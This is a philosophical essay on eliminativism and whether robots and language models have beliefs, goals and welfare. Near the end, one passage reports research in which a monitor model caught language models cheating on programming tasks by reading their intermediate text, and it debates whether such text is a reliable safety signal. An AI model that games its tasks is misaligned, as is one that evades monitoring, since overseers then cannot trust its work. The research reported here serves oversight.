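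Other researchers study how people understand one another's minds. Bertram Malle found that people cite beliefs more often when explaining their own actions, and desires more often when explaining other people's. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack says he wrote to the mayor because he thought the mayor would listen, while Jill says Jack wanted to change the city's housing policy. In 2021 Mohsen Jamali and colleagues reported finding cells in the human frontal lobe whose activity reflected what someone else believed, including when that belief was false.

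This research is weaker evidence that beliefs exist than it may appear. It shows that people, perhaps using particular brain cells, keep track of what others believe. Psychologists could also study how people reason about ghosts, and that wouldn't show that ghosts exist. The research on decisions is more relevant because it uses something like belief and desire to explain people's choices.

Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski write in *Unreal Beliefs* that hardly anyone now defends the radical view of the 1980s, although philosophers have recently revived the debate about whether beliefs are real. The radical view's unpopularity doesn't refute it, and scientists may keep a word out of habit. Their response when everyday categories failed is more informative. They revised the categories, as Patricia Churchland came to expect, by dividing memory into several kinds, separating threat responses from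 felt fear, and working out when intentions fail to produce action.

For belief and desire, the present situation is closer to a division of labour than to elimination. A neuroscientist can explain how a synapse changes without mentioning what the animal believes, while a psychologist who studies gym attendance asks people what they intend, and neither has given the other a reason to stop. Paul Churchland's 1981 forecast that neuroscience would displace these terms could still come true, but it would need a science that can explain why someone takes an umbrella at least as well as that person's friends can, and that finds nothing in the person like an expectation of rain.

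## Whether robots have minds to describe

If a delivery robot receives a forecast of rain and fetches a waterproof cover before it sets out, an engineer might say it believed it would rain and wanted to keep the parcels dry, much as the friend explained why the woman took her umbrella. Philosophers disagree about whether this explanation could be literally true of the robot, mostly because they disagree about what having a mind requires. Eliminativists doubt that such an explanation is true even of the woman.

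### Putnam's robots and McCarthy's thermostat

In "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964), Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who did much to develop functionalism, imagined robots whose internal states cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the same pattern as a person's mental states. Such a robot would report seeing red and argue about whether its sensations were identical with states of its circuits. A scientist could know all this and still wonder whether the robot was conscious. Putnam thought that no further discovery would settle the matter, because the everyday rules for using "conscious" don't cover such a case, and people would have to decide how to extend the word. He recommended calling the robots conscious, since he thought it as silly to discriminate by the hardness of someone's body as by the colour of their skin.

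Putnam also answered the objection that a robot has no character of its own because an engineer could reprogram it at any time. He pointed out that scientists might one day be able to do the same to people, and this wouldn't show that people now lack characters.

His conclusion depends on the premise that the robot's consciousness is not a further fact beyond how the robot works and behaves. This is easier to accept for belief than for pain. If someone crushes the robot's hand, it seems that either the robot feels pain or it doesn't, however people decide to describe it.

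John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, argued in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979) that it is legitimate to say a machine has a belief when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, repair or improve the machine. He said that even a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he thought a theory of belief would be simpler if it included such cases, just as arithmetic is simpler if it includes zero and one.

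A thermostat can't connect its belief with anything else, but the delivery robot can combine the forecast with its route and cargo, so the engineer's description conveys more. Still, applying McCarthy's test requires knowing what information "she believed it would rain" gives about a person. If it implies only that she had some state that tracked the weather and guided what she did, the robot may pass. If it implies that she had a sentence in her head or a feeling of expectation, both she and the robot may fail.

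### The Chinese room

John Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), restated an argument he had first published ten years earlier. He doesn't understand Chinese. He imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English, which tells him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones people hand in. The rules identify the symbols only by shape. Someone outside asks in Chinese what his favourite colour is, and by following the rules he replies that it is blue, though he also likes green. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle draws this general argument from the story:

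- A computer program consists only of rules for manipulating symbols by their form, or syntax.
- Minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
- Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
- So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as biological machines. He allows that someone might make a thinking machine out of silicon. But he argues that it would need causal powers equivalent to those by which brains produce thought, and that a program doesn't supply them. He compares a simulated mind with a simulated stomach, which can't digest a pizza. The comparison is persuasive for pain but less so for arithmetic, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers does find their sum.

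Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another reply is that if engineers put the computer in a robot with cameras and movable arms, its symbols would have causal connections with the things they are supposed to be about. In 1980 Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the cameras, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols.

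This shows that the man inside wouldn't learn what the symbols mean, but it doesn't show that the robot's symbols would be meaningless. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a beaver's tail-slap means danger because such slaps have helped beavers escape danger, and no part of the beaver has to interpret it. If rain regularly causes a symbol in the robot, and the robot has learned to use that symbol to protect its load, the symbol might have content in the same way.

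### The luminous room

In the same issue of *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also agreed that a machine could lack conscious intelligence and still pass the Turing test, in which it has to converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. But they denied that he was entitled to his third premise, which is so close to his conclusion that he was assuming what he needed to prove.

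They made the point with an argument that someone might have given soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

- Electricity and magnetism are forces.
- The essential property of light is luminance.
- Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
- So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

To support the third premise, the critic asks Maxwell to imagine a man waving a magnet in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. Maxwell could reply that the man is moving the magnet about a million billion times too slowly. At one wave a second, each wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the moon, whereas a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. Maxwell would be right, though the critic might laugh at this reply.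 The experiment seems convincing only because the critic doesn't yet know what light is.

Paul and Patricia Churchland thought Searle was relying on the same kind of ignorance. They argued that nobody knows how brains produce meaning, so the apparent lack of meaning in a room full of symbols is poor evidence that manipulating symbols could never produce it, and only research could settle the question.

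Searle answered that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could trace how they produce everything that light does. Symbols considered only as symbols have no effects, except that they determine the next step of the program. They also have no fixed meaning. In the room, he could treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while someone at the window treated them as predictions about the stock market. The computer running the program does have physical effects, but defenders of the view he was attacking say that its physical make-up doesn't matter.

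Searle seems right that syntax alone doesn't fix meaning. But according to the Churchlands, researchers in artificial intelligence expected thought to come from symbols suitably connected to inputs and outputs, not from syntax alone. In the delivery robot, one symbol appears when the forecast is for rain and makes the robot fetch the cover. An observer could still read the symbol as a chess move, but that reading would not explain when it appears or what the robot then does. Searle's third premise may therefore be true without settling whether robots have thoughts.

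### Machines built more like brains

The Churchlands also doubted that anyone would make a thinking machine by writing rules for manipulating symbols, but their reason was that such programs performed badly. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet programs for recognising objects took far longer than an animal's visual system. The Churchlands thought the brain was quicker because it handles millions of signals at once, and they expected more from artificial networks that worked in a similar way.

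Searle replied with a Chinese gym, in which many people who know no Chinese act as the units in such a network. The Churchlands answered that no single neuron understands English either. They also calculated that a fair simulation would need at least 100 trillion people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, because a brain has about 100 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each. They thought that if someone did assemble such a system, modelled faithfully on a human brain, it would be natural to assume that it could think.

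Searle's better objection was that a computer working one step at a time can compute anything that a parallel machine can. Even in 1990, researchers usually ran their networks on ordinary computers. If a slow simulation of a network thinks, then thinking depends on how the network is organised, not on whether its units work simultaneously. The Churchlands could accept this, since they argued that an artificial brain need not copy a real one in every respect. Requiring it to do so, they wrote, would be like requiring an artificial flying device to lay eggs. They cited the engineer Carver Mead, whose team had built an artificial retina from electronic circuits. It didn't see anything, because it had no brain to send its signals to, but it responded to light much as a cat's retina does, without using any brain chemicals.

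In 1981, Paul Churchland told a story about an alchemist who counts anything with enough of gold's familiar properties as gold. An engineer who makes a robot talk and act as if it had beliefs may likewise have reproduced the outward signs of intelligence without producing intelligence. The Churchlands similarly rejected the Turing test because they thought it mattered what went on inside the machine.

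Networks have since done much of what the Churchlands hoped for. Patricia Churchland discussed language models in Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Dr. Patricia Churchland*, an undated interview that mentions LaMDA, a model Google announced in 2021. She said that artificial networks are more like brains than programmed computers are, because they learn from examples, and that language models leave older programming methods "in the dust". But she said that brains are still very different from these networks, which resemble at most the cortex, and that a person with a beautiful cortex and nothing else couldn't swat a fly. She thought that controlling a robot's movements had turned out to be harder than using language, and suspected that this would surprise philosophers.

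Matthew Brown, a former doctoral student of Paul Churchland, applies Churchland's ideas to language models in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (APA Blog, 2026). He argues that the common claim that these models don't really reason relies on a piece of folk psychology, the idea that reasoning means drawing conclusions from sentences by logical rules. If Churchland is right, reasoning means transforming one pattern of activity into another in a space that maps the subject in question, and language models do this. Brown adds that they learn about the world second-hand, through language, which Churchland often criticised as a poor medium for representing the world.

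Brown's reply shows that a critic can't take the everyday picture of reasoning for granted. But the small network that distinguished mines from rocks also transformed patterns in a space that mapped its subject, and few people would say that it reasoned. An account based on Churchland's ideas therefore needs a criterion for how much more is required, just as McCarthy's needs one for distinguishing a person from a thermostat.

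### The robot that guards a sleeper

Some critics grant that a robot's states are about things but say that their content comes from the robot's makers, as a road sign's does. Daniel Dennett answered them in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He imagined a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until then. The capsule must survive 400 years without its owner's help. A fixed site might become unsafe, so the sleeper puts the capsule in a giant robot that can move, find energy and avoid danger.

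The designer can't foresee every threat, so the robot has to make its own plans. It will meet other robots competing for the same fuel and must decide which to cooperate with and which to avoid. Over the centuries it may adopt goals its designer never considered, some of which may not serve the sleeper. The critics say the robot has no purposes of its own, however cleverly it behaves, because it exists only to serve someone else's.

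Dennett then used the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of animals as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection favoured whatever helped to preserve and copy genes, so people, like the sleeper's robot, were built for something else's survival. If people's purposes are real despite this origin, and not just borrowed, the robot's can be real too.

Critics can object that the designer intended the robot to protect the capsule, whereas nobody had people's purposes in mind before people existed, so people didn't borrow theirs. The purposes do have different origins, but that doesn't show that a purpose is less real because someone intended it. Parents sometimes bring up a child to run the family business, and the child may grow up wanting to run it. Rosenberg would reject the argument at an earlier point, because he denies that selection gives anyone purposes. He would then have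 to deny that either the person or the robot has them.

Dennett's argument applies only to a robot that makes and revises its own plans. In a book quoted in Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". They think the goals that organise these systems' behaviour belong largely to the people who choose the training data and rewards, but that engineers could build AI with its own goal systems in future. Dennett could agree, since he claimed only that having a designer doesn't rule out having purposes.

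### If nobody has beliefs

Most people who deny that robots have beliefs assume that humans do have them. An eliminativist can't draw this contrast. If there are no beliefs, then neither a delivery robot nor a woman carrying an umbrella believes that it will rain, though the two may differ in many other ways.

Searle's argument also no longer shows a difference between brains and programs if eliminativism extends to content. Rosenberg would deny Searle's second premise, that human minds have contents, so he could accept that no program produces meaning and add that no brain does either. The Churchlands don't go that far. They wrote that a mound of fresh dirt signifies a gopher to a coyote as well as to a person, and they expected neuroscientists to explain how.

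Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues make a related argument about language models in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They examine critics' claim that a model has no beliefs because it is only multiplying matrices, or only predicting the next piece of text. They point out that a mechanical explanation excludes a mental one only if the two compete. Neuroscientists can explain a person's movements by her neurons, and most people don't think this shows that she has no beliefs. Critics must therefore either accept the same argument against human minds or explain why the two explanations compete only for models.

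The Churchlands' case for eliminativism rests on folk psychology's poor record as a theory. They never argued that beliefs don't exist simply because neurons move people's arms. That argument would also eliminate temperature, since the motion of molecules explains what a gas does. So finding a mechanism in a person or a machine doesn't show that it has no beliefs. Whether it has them depends on whether describing it in terms of beliefs explains something and whether its states are enough like beliefs.

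Grzankowski and colleagues argue that mental explanations of language models can be better than mechanical ones. "It predicts the next word" is true of everything a language model writes, so that description doesn't predict which problems the model will solve. The hypothesis that the model can keep track of what others believe does, and researchers can test it with new stories.

Critics also point to odd failures by language models. In one old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and at the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash. But people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody infers that these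 people can't reason. One such failure proves little about a model either, though enough of them across different tasks would be good evidence that it lacks the ability those tasks require.

### When a machine fits folk psychology better than a person does

The parity between robots and people has an exception, because even if folk psychology is false of people, engineers could build a machine that it describes correctly.

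Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe Smallville, a simulated town of language agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent combined a language model with a file of English sentences recording its observations, traits and plans. The program retrieved the sentences that seemed relevant, and the language model used them to plan the agent's next actions. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

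Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that these agents satisfy Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, and that their inner language is English. The agents' stored sentences are also separate in the way Ramsey, Stich and Garon said beliefs must be. A programmer could delete "the party is on Valentine's Day" from the file without changing anything else in it.

If human beliefs don't exist because brains contain nothing like separate sentences, these agents might have beliefs although people don't. An eliminativist could reply that engineers have only built a model of a false theory. If someone built a clockwork model of the heavens with real crystal spheres, Ptolemy's followers would be right about the model but still wrong about the sky. An eliminativist who gives this reply can still deny that people have beliefs, but concedes that the agents may have them.

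Two doubts remain about the agents. Much of an agent's information isn't in its file. The file may contain the forecast of rain, but the information that waterproof covers keep things dry is spread through the language model's weights. The file's sentences also get their meanings from English speakers, so Searle would say that they mean something only to a reader. Dennett would answer that the agent's use of them is enough to give them meaning.

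Whether eliminativism applies equally to robots and people depends on the argument for it. Rosenberg's argument applies to both, because he thinks no physical state can be about anything. An argument based on how brains store information applies only to systems that store it the same way. Churchland's complaint that folk psychology can't explain sleep or mental illness doesn't apply to a robot that has neither.

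### Generalized attitudes

Chalmers proposes a way to describe machines without first settling whether they have minds. Words such as "belief" and "desire" have human associations, including consciousness. Engineers already speak more neutrally of a system's models, goals and probabilities. Chalmers suggests defining generalized propositional attitudes. Like beliefs and desires, these represent how things are or could be and help explain what a system does, but they don't require a mind.

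A thermostat set to 70 degrees Fahrenheit in a room at 60 would have two generalized attitudes, since it represents the temperature as 60 and aims at 70. The contents of these attitudes don't need to be structured like sentences. Chalmers also counts a mouse's internal map, because it represents places as arranged in a certain way and can do so accurately or inaccurately.

He mentions the Churchlands' complaint that belief and desire are crude categories, and allows that researchers may need to replace them with better ones. But he thinks any good explanation of people or machines will need something like goals and models. The Churchlands could accept much of this, since they think brains represent the world. Rosenberg couldn't accept the part about models, because a model has to be about the world and he denies that brain states are about anything.

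Chalmers runs some risk of repeating the imaginary alchemist's trick of redefining a failed theory's terms so loosely that nothing could count against them. He avoids this if the new categories make definite predictions. If the thermostat aims at 70 degrees, the heating should switch off once the room reaches that temperature. If the delivery robot has the goal of keeping parcels dry, it should look for shelter when the cover is missing.

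Grzankowski and colleagues go slightly further, arguing that a system which meets Fodor's conditions for belief has a real mental state, even if human belief turns out to involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion. They are more cautious about consciousness. If Fodor's theory of human belief is false, they still have to explain why a state that fits it should be called a belief. They answer that his conditions pick out a basic kind of mental state. This is plausible, but it is close to the point eliminativists and their critics were already disputing.

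In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming argues that people will need to understand AI systems in psychological as well as computational terms. He denies that this is "wild anthropomorphism", because the systems now have abilities that people until recently associated only with human minds. His view doesn't require these terms to come from everyday psychology. Researchers could develop new categories for machines more easily than for people, since machines have no long tradition of describing themselves.

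### What would be left of welfare

If robots have desires, it may be possible to wrong them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for this by combining theories of the mind with theories of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the one living it. They say language agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories of what these are. On a popular theory of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. Together, these claims imply that the agent in Smallville was better off if people came to its party.

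Eliminativism would undermine this argument, but it would do the same to the argument for human welfare. How much would be lost depends on the theory of welfare:

| What makes a life go well | Whether language agents could have it, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | If there are no beliefs or desires |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings | Probably not | People still have it |
| Being pleased that things are so | Possibly | Nobody has it |
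| Getting what one wants | Yes | Nobody has it |
| Goods such as knowledge, reasoning and achievement | Yes, in several cases | Nobody has knowledge if it requires belief, and the other goods need a new description |

On the second and third theories, eliminativism implies that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Hardly anyone could accept this about a person in agony. An eliminativist who keeps sensations can say that pain is bad because of how it feels, whether or not anyone wants it to stop. She could then hold that people and many animals have welfare and that unfeeling robots don't. Such robots would be very different from people morally, even though neither would have beliefs.

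Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that welfare requires consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Giving it a single, unchanging experience of a white visual field wouldn't seem to make its achievements or satisfied desires any more valuable. They conclude that consciousness as such can't be what gives a being welfare. The example is a good argument against the view that any experience is enough. But someone could still hold that a being must be able to feel something about how its life is going, and the white field doesn't give it that ability.

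They think there is a significant chance that some artificial systems have welfare, though they don't claim to have proved it. They also think it would be wrong to harm these systems without a benefit that makes up for the harm. Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right and welfare depends on feeling, a robot could have every state that guides a person's choices and still have no welfare.

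An eliminativist might instead look for whatever neuroscientists replace desire with, such as brain states that rank possible outcomes and guide choices between them. She would then have to say whether satisfying these states matters morally. If it does, and she defines them only by how they are organised, a sufficiently complex robot could have them too. If it matters only when the states come with feeling, she has to find out which systems feel. Either way, she cannot justify treating a robot as she likes merely by saying that it has no desires, since she thinks the same is true of people.

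## What mental descriptions of robots add and cost in use

People talk about what robots want without settling whether robots have minds. Whether people should talk this way depends partly on what it helps them predict and what mistakes it leads them to make.

They do the same with much simpler things than robots. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student kept almost entirely to geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, commonly about two men and a woman.

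Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 other students, and all but two described human actions. Their stories varied more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill, and in another he was a father arguing with his wife about their child. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the psychologists had moved between exposures, so any plan behind the movements was theirs. But the mental words were also useful. Heider and Simmel used the word "fight" for the triangles in their own summary, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

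### Explaining what a humanoid robot does

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, asked 106 Italian speakers about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each of 34 scenes had three photographs, a mechanical explanation of what the robot was doing, such as a need for calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental). The average was 40.73, so overall they leaned towards the mechanical explanations.

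The researchers emphasised that this average was well above zero, but that proves little, because people moving the slider at random would have averaged about 50. The differences between scenes are more informative, with average scores for the same robot ranging from about 10 to 78. People evidently thought that mental explanations suited some of its actions much better than others, although the wording of the explanations also varied.

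In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) compared how people explain the same act, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning one, when a person does it and when a robot does it. Participants rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, and their ratings for the person and the robot did not differ reliably in 46 of 58 comparisons. According to Marchesi and colleagues, participants were less confident in their ratings of the robot.

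Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle reported in 2019 that when people explain acts in their own words, they use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including beliefs and desires, but at somewhat different rates. People don't extend every part of folk psychology to robots, though. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the humanlike explanations that people expected from a robot mentioned what it perceived, wanted or thought, and very few mentioned feelings or choices.

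### Speaking as if a robot wants something

None of these results shows that people think robots have beliefs. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can ascribe a belief to a robot, in Dennett's sense, without thinking that the belief really exists. He adds that few studies were designed to test whether people think robots have minds. Someone who moves the slider towards "curious" would make the same predictions whether she thinks iCub is curious or just finds this the handiest description of the photographs.

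People's behavior toward robots may reveal more than the words they choose. Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* reports an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to under another while Pepper looked away. 19% of viewers explained Pepper's behavior by attributing to it the belief that the person was deceiving it. These viewers were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

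This looks like more than a way of speaking, but it doesn't show that they thought Pepper had a mind. A chess player can guard against a computer's traps without thinking the computer is cunning. The viewers who saw suspicion in Pepper may also have already been more suspicious people. Their explanation was probably wrong, since Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on information about objects around them, not on beliefs about what people think. Someone who expects such a robot to notice a trick may trust it with a job it can't do.

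### Two sensors and two motors

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines that seem to have emotions although they have very few parts. One kind has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, and each wheel has its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, which turns faster when the sensor receives more light.

Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 5 and the right sensor reads 3. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. Braitenberg said this vehicle is afraid of the lamp. If each sensor instead drives the opposite wheel, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings left and speeds up as the light gets stronger, until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called this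 vehicle aggressive.

The two words describe these movements well, but they also suggest things that aren't true. If the lamp is straight ahead, both sensors of the "frightened" vehicle read the same, and it drives into the lamp at increasing speed. Someone who believed the vehicle was afraid would have expected it to move away from the lamp.

Braitenberg thought that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out from its behaviour how it functions, and that people who try to work this out tend to overestimate its complexity. One reason is that many different mechanisms can produce the same movements. Another is that some of the complexity comes from the surroundings. Among a dozen lamps, the frightened vehicle will swerve, creep and dash, and an onlooker may credit it with a plan when only the arrangement of the lamps is complicated. Hull had recommended that psychologists imagine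 a rat as a robot to avoid reading their own minds into it, but people evidently read their minds into robots too.

### A program called UNDERSTAND

Drew McDermott, an artificial intelligence researcher, argued in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976) that programmers make this mistake too, even though they know how their programs work. Typically, a programmer names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then assumes that it understands something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone, himself included, that it did any understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

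McDermott's test doesn't rule out mental terms. If G0034 answers questions about a story it has never processed, the programmer can use the answers to argue that the old name was right.

Researchers are now having a similar argument about language models. Many of these models produce a long text before their final answer, which companies often call "reasoning" or "thinking". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that these names confuse people about how the models work and lead to questionable research.

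*Beyond Semantics* (2025), by some of the same researchers, supplies experimental evidence. The team trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search method. The models often wrote invalid steps and still reached a correct solution. Other models, trained on examples in which the steps belonged to a different maze, did about as well, and sometimes better. The intermediate text therefore improved the answers without describing how to reach them. The researchers concluded that it is unwise to rely on such text to check whether a model is safe until someone shows that it corresponds to what happens inside the model.

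Other researchers have found the text informative. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught considerably more cheating when it could read the other model's intermediate text than when it saw only its actions. The maze models were also small and had never learned English, so they may be a poor guide to models that have learned it.

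Both sides agree that the text can help a model reach its answer. They disagree about whether the text also shows how the model reached it, and the evidence suggests that this depends on the model and the task. Calling the text "thinking" encourages people to assume that it always does. Human explanations can fail in this way too, as when the shoppers who chose stockings by their position never mentioned position. Nobody inferred that the shoppers hadn't been thinking, so an unreliable record doesn't show that a model isn't thinking either.

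### The robot and the charger

Mental descriptions of a robot are useful if they predict its behavior better than other descriptions do, and researchers have found ways to measure this. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description gives rules for how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description gives a goal and derives the system's actions from it. If the two are equally likely before the system is observed, then by Bayes' rule the odds between them afterward equal the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what the system did.

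Suppose that the delivery robot is in the bottom left corner of a large room divided into squares, facing right. Its charger is two squares to the right and two squares up. The robot moves right, right, up and up. An engineer wrote down two hypotheses before it set off:

- The robot has the goal of reaching the charger. At each step it makes a move that brings it closer with probability 0.9, choosing evenly if two moves would do so.
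- The robot follows a fixed rule, which is to keep going in the same direction until it meets a wall. It obeys the rule with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise makes one of the other three moves at random.

At first, moving right and moving up both bring the robot closer to the charger, so under the goal each has a probability of 0.45. Once the robot is directly below the charger, only moving up brings it closer. Under the fixed rule, the turn upwards is an error, with a probability of 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

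| Move | Probability under the goal | Probability under the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Up | 0.9 | 0.033 |
| Up | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four | 0.164 | 0.024 |

The odds are 0.164/0.0243, or 6.75 to 1 in favour of the goal. The engineer then puts the robot back in its corner, facing right, and places the charger three squares above it. The robot goes up three times. The probability of this is 0.9³, or 0.729, if the robot has the goal, and 0.033 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.027, if it follows the fixed rule. This trip favours the goal by 27 to 1, and multiplying the odds from the two trips gives about 182 to 1.

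After the first trip, a sceptic could propose a rule that fits it better, "go right, right, up, up". With the same error rate, this rule gives the moves a probability of 0.9⁴, or 0.656, four times as high as the goal does. But there are 256 possible lists of four moves, and the sceptic picked this one after seeing the path. If all the lists were equally likely beforehand, the average probability they give the path is only 1/256, or about 0.004. The engineer's choice of goal needs the same correction. If the robot might have been heading for any of four objects in the room, her 0.164 falls to no less than 0.041, which is still about ten times as high as the sceptic's average.

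A different rule, "move towards the charger's signal", can give every move the same probability as the goal does, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 1 however many trips the robot makes. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a thermostat, which McCarthy credited with beliefs. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple and predict equally well.

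### Circles, balloons and a mouse

Orseau and colleagues ran tests in which they moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, the odds still strongly favoured an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device.

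Their devices could respond only to the square in front of them and to their own last move. None could detect a balloon from across the grid, as one of Braitenberg's vehicles detects a lamp, so the odds of 940 to 1 are only against a rather limited set of devices. The method also allows only two descriptions, even when neither fits. It gave odds of about 12 to 1 that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although both descriptions predicted its moves badly.

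MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the rival rule with pure chance. They measure how much better someone can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives 0.8 to the move towards the cheese and 0.2 to the other. Its average log probability is

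0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

while random guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. So would one that always avoided it, because the cheese predicts its moves equally well.

In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the best possible strategy for reaching a target area got a lower goal-directedness score as they made the area larger. This makes sense because hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any predictable system gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as making exactly the movements it makes. The researchers therefore thought that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not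 be very informative.

Later work has applied the idea to larger systems. In 2025 Tom Everitt, one of MacDermott's co-authors, and his colleagues used separate subtasks to estimate how well language models could do on a longer task, then compared the estimates with how well the models did when given the whole task as a goal. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. *Intentional policy graphs*, published in 2026, describes a way to explain artificial agents' behaviour by their desires and intentions, and tests it on a cooking game and on driving. It gives the example of a cook who is asked why she put a pot on the hob. She will probably say that she wants to cook some pasta, not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free. Her answer also tells the listener what she is likely to do next.

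### What the odds leave open

With odds of 182 to 1, the engineer can reasonably expect the robot to head for the charger if she moves the charger again within the same room. The odds are a poorer guide to what the robot will do in a corridor or behind a glass door. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal may predict behaviour well in one setting only because it coincides with the system's real goal there. If the charger is also the brightest thing in the room, the robot may be heading for the light. The engineer can test this by putting a lamp elsewhere.

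The engineer also can't tell from the odds what is inside the robot. It might have two crossed wires or a stored map with the charger marked on it. For Dennett, a belief requires only a sufficiently rich and reliable pattern of behaviour, which two short trips hardly provide. Fodor would want to know whether the robot has a map. The engineer can look for one and, if she finds it, change the charger's position on the map without moving the real charger. If the robot then drives to the wrong square, it has a state that represents where the charger is, guides its movements and can be mistaken. An eliminativist could accept both that result and the odds but still deny that the state is enough like a belief to be called one.
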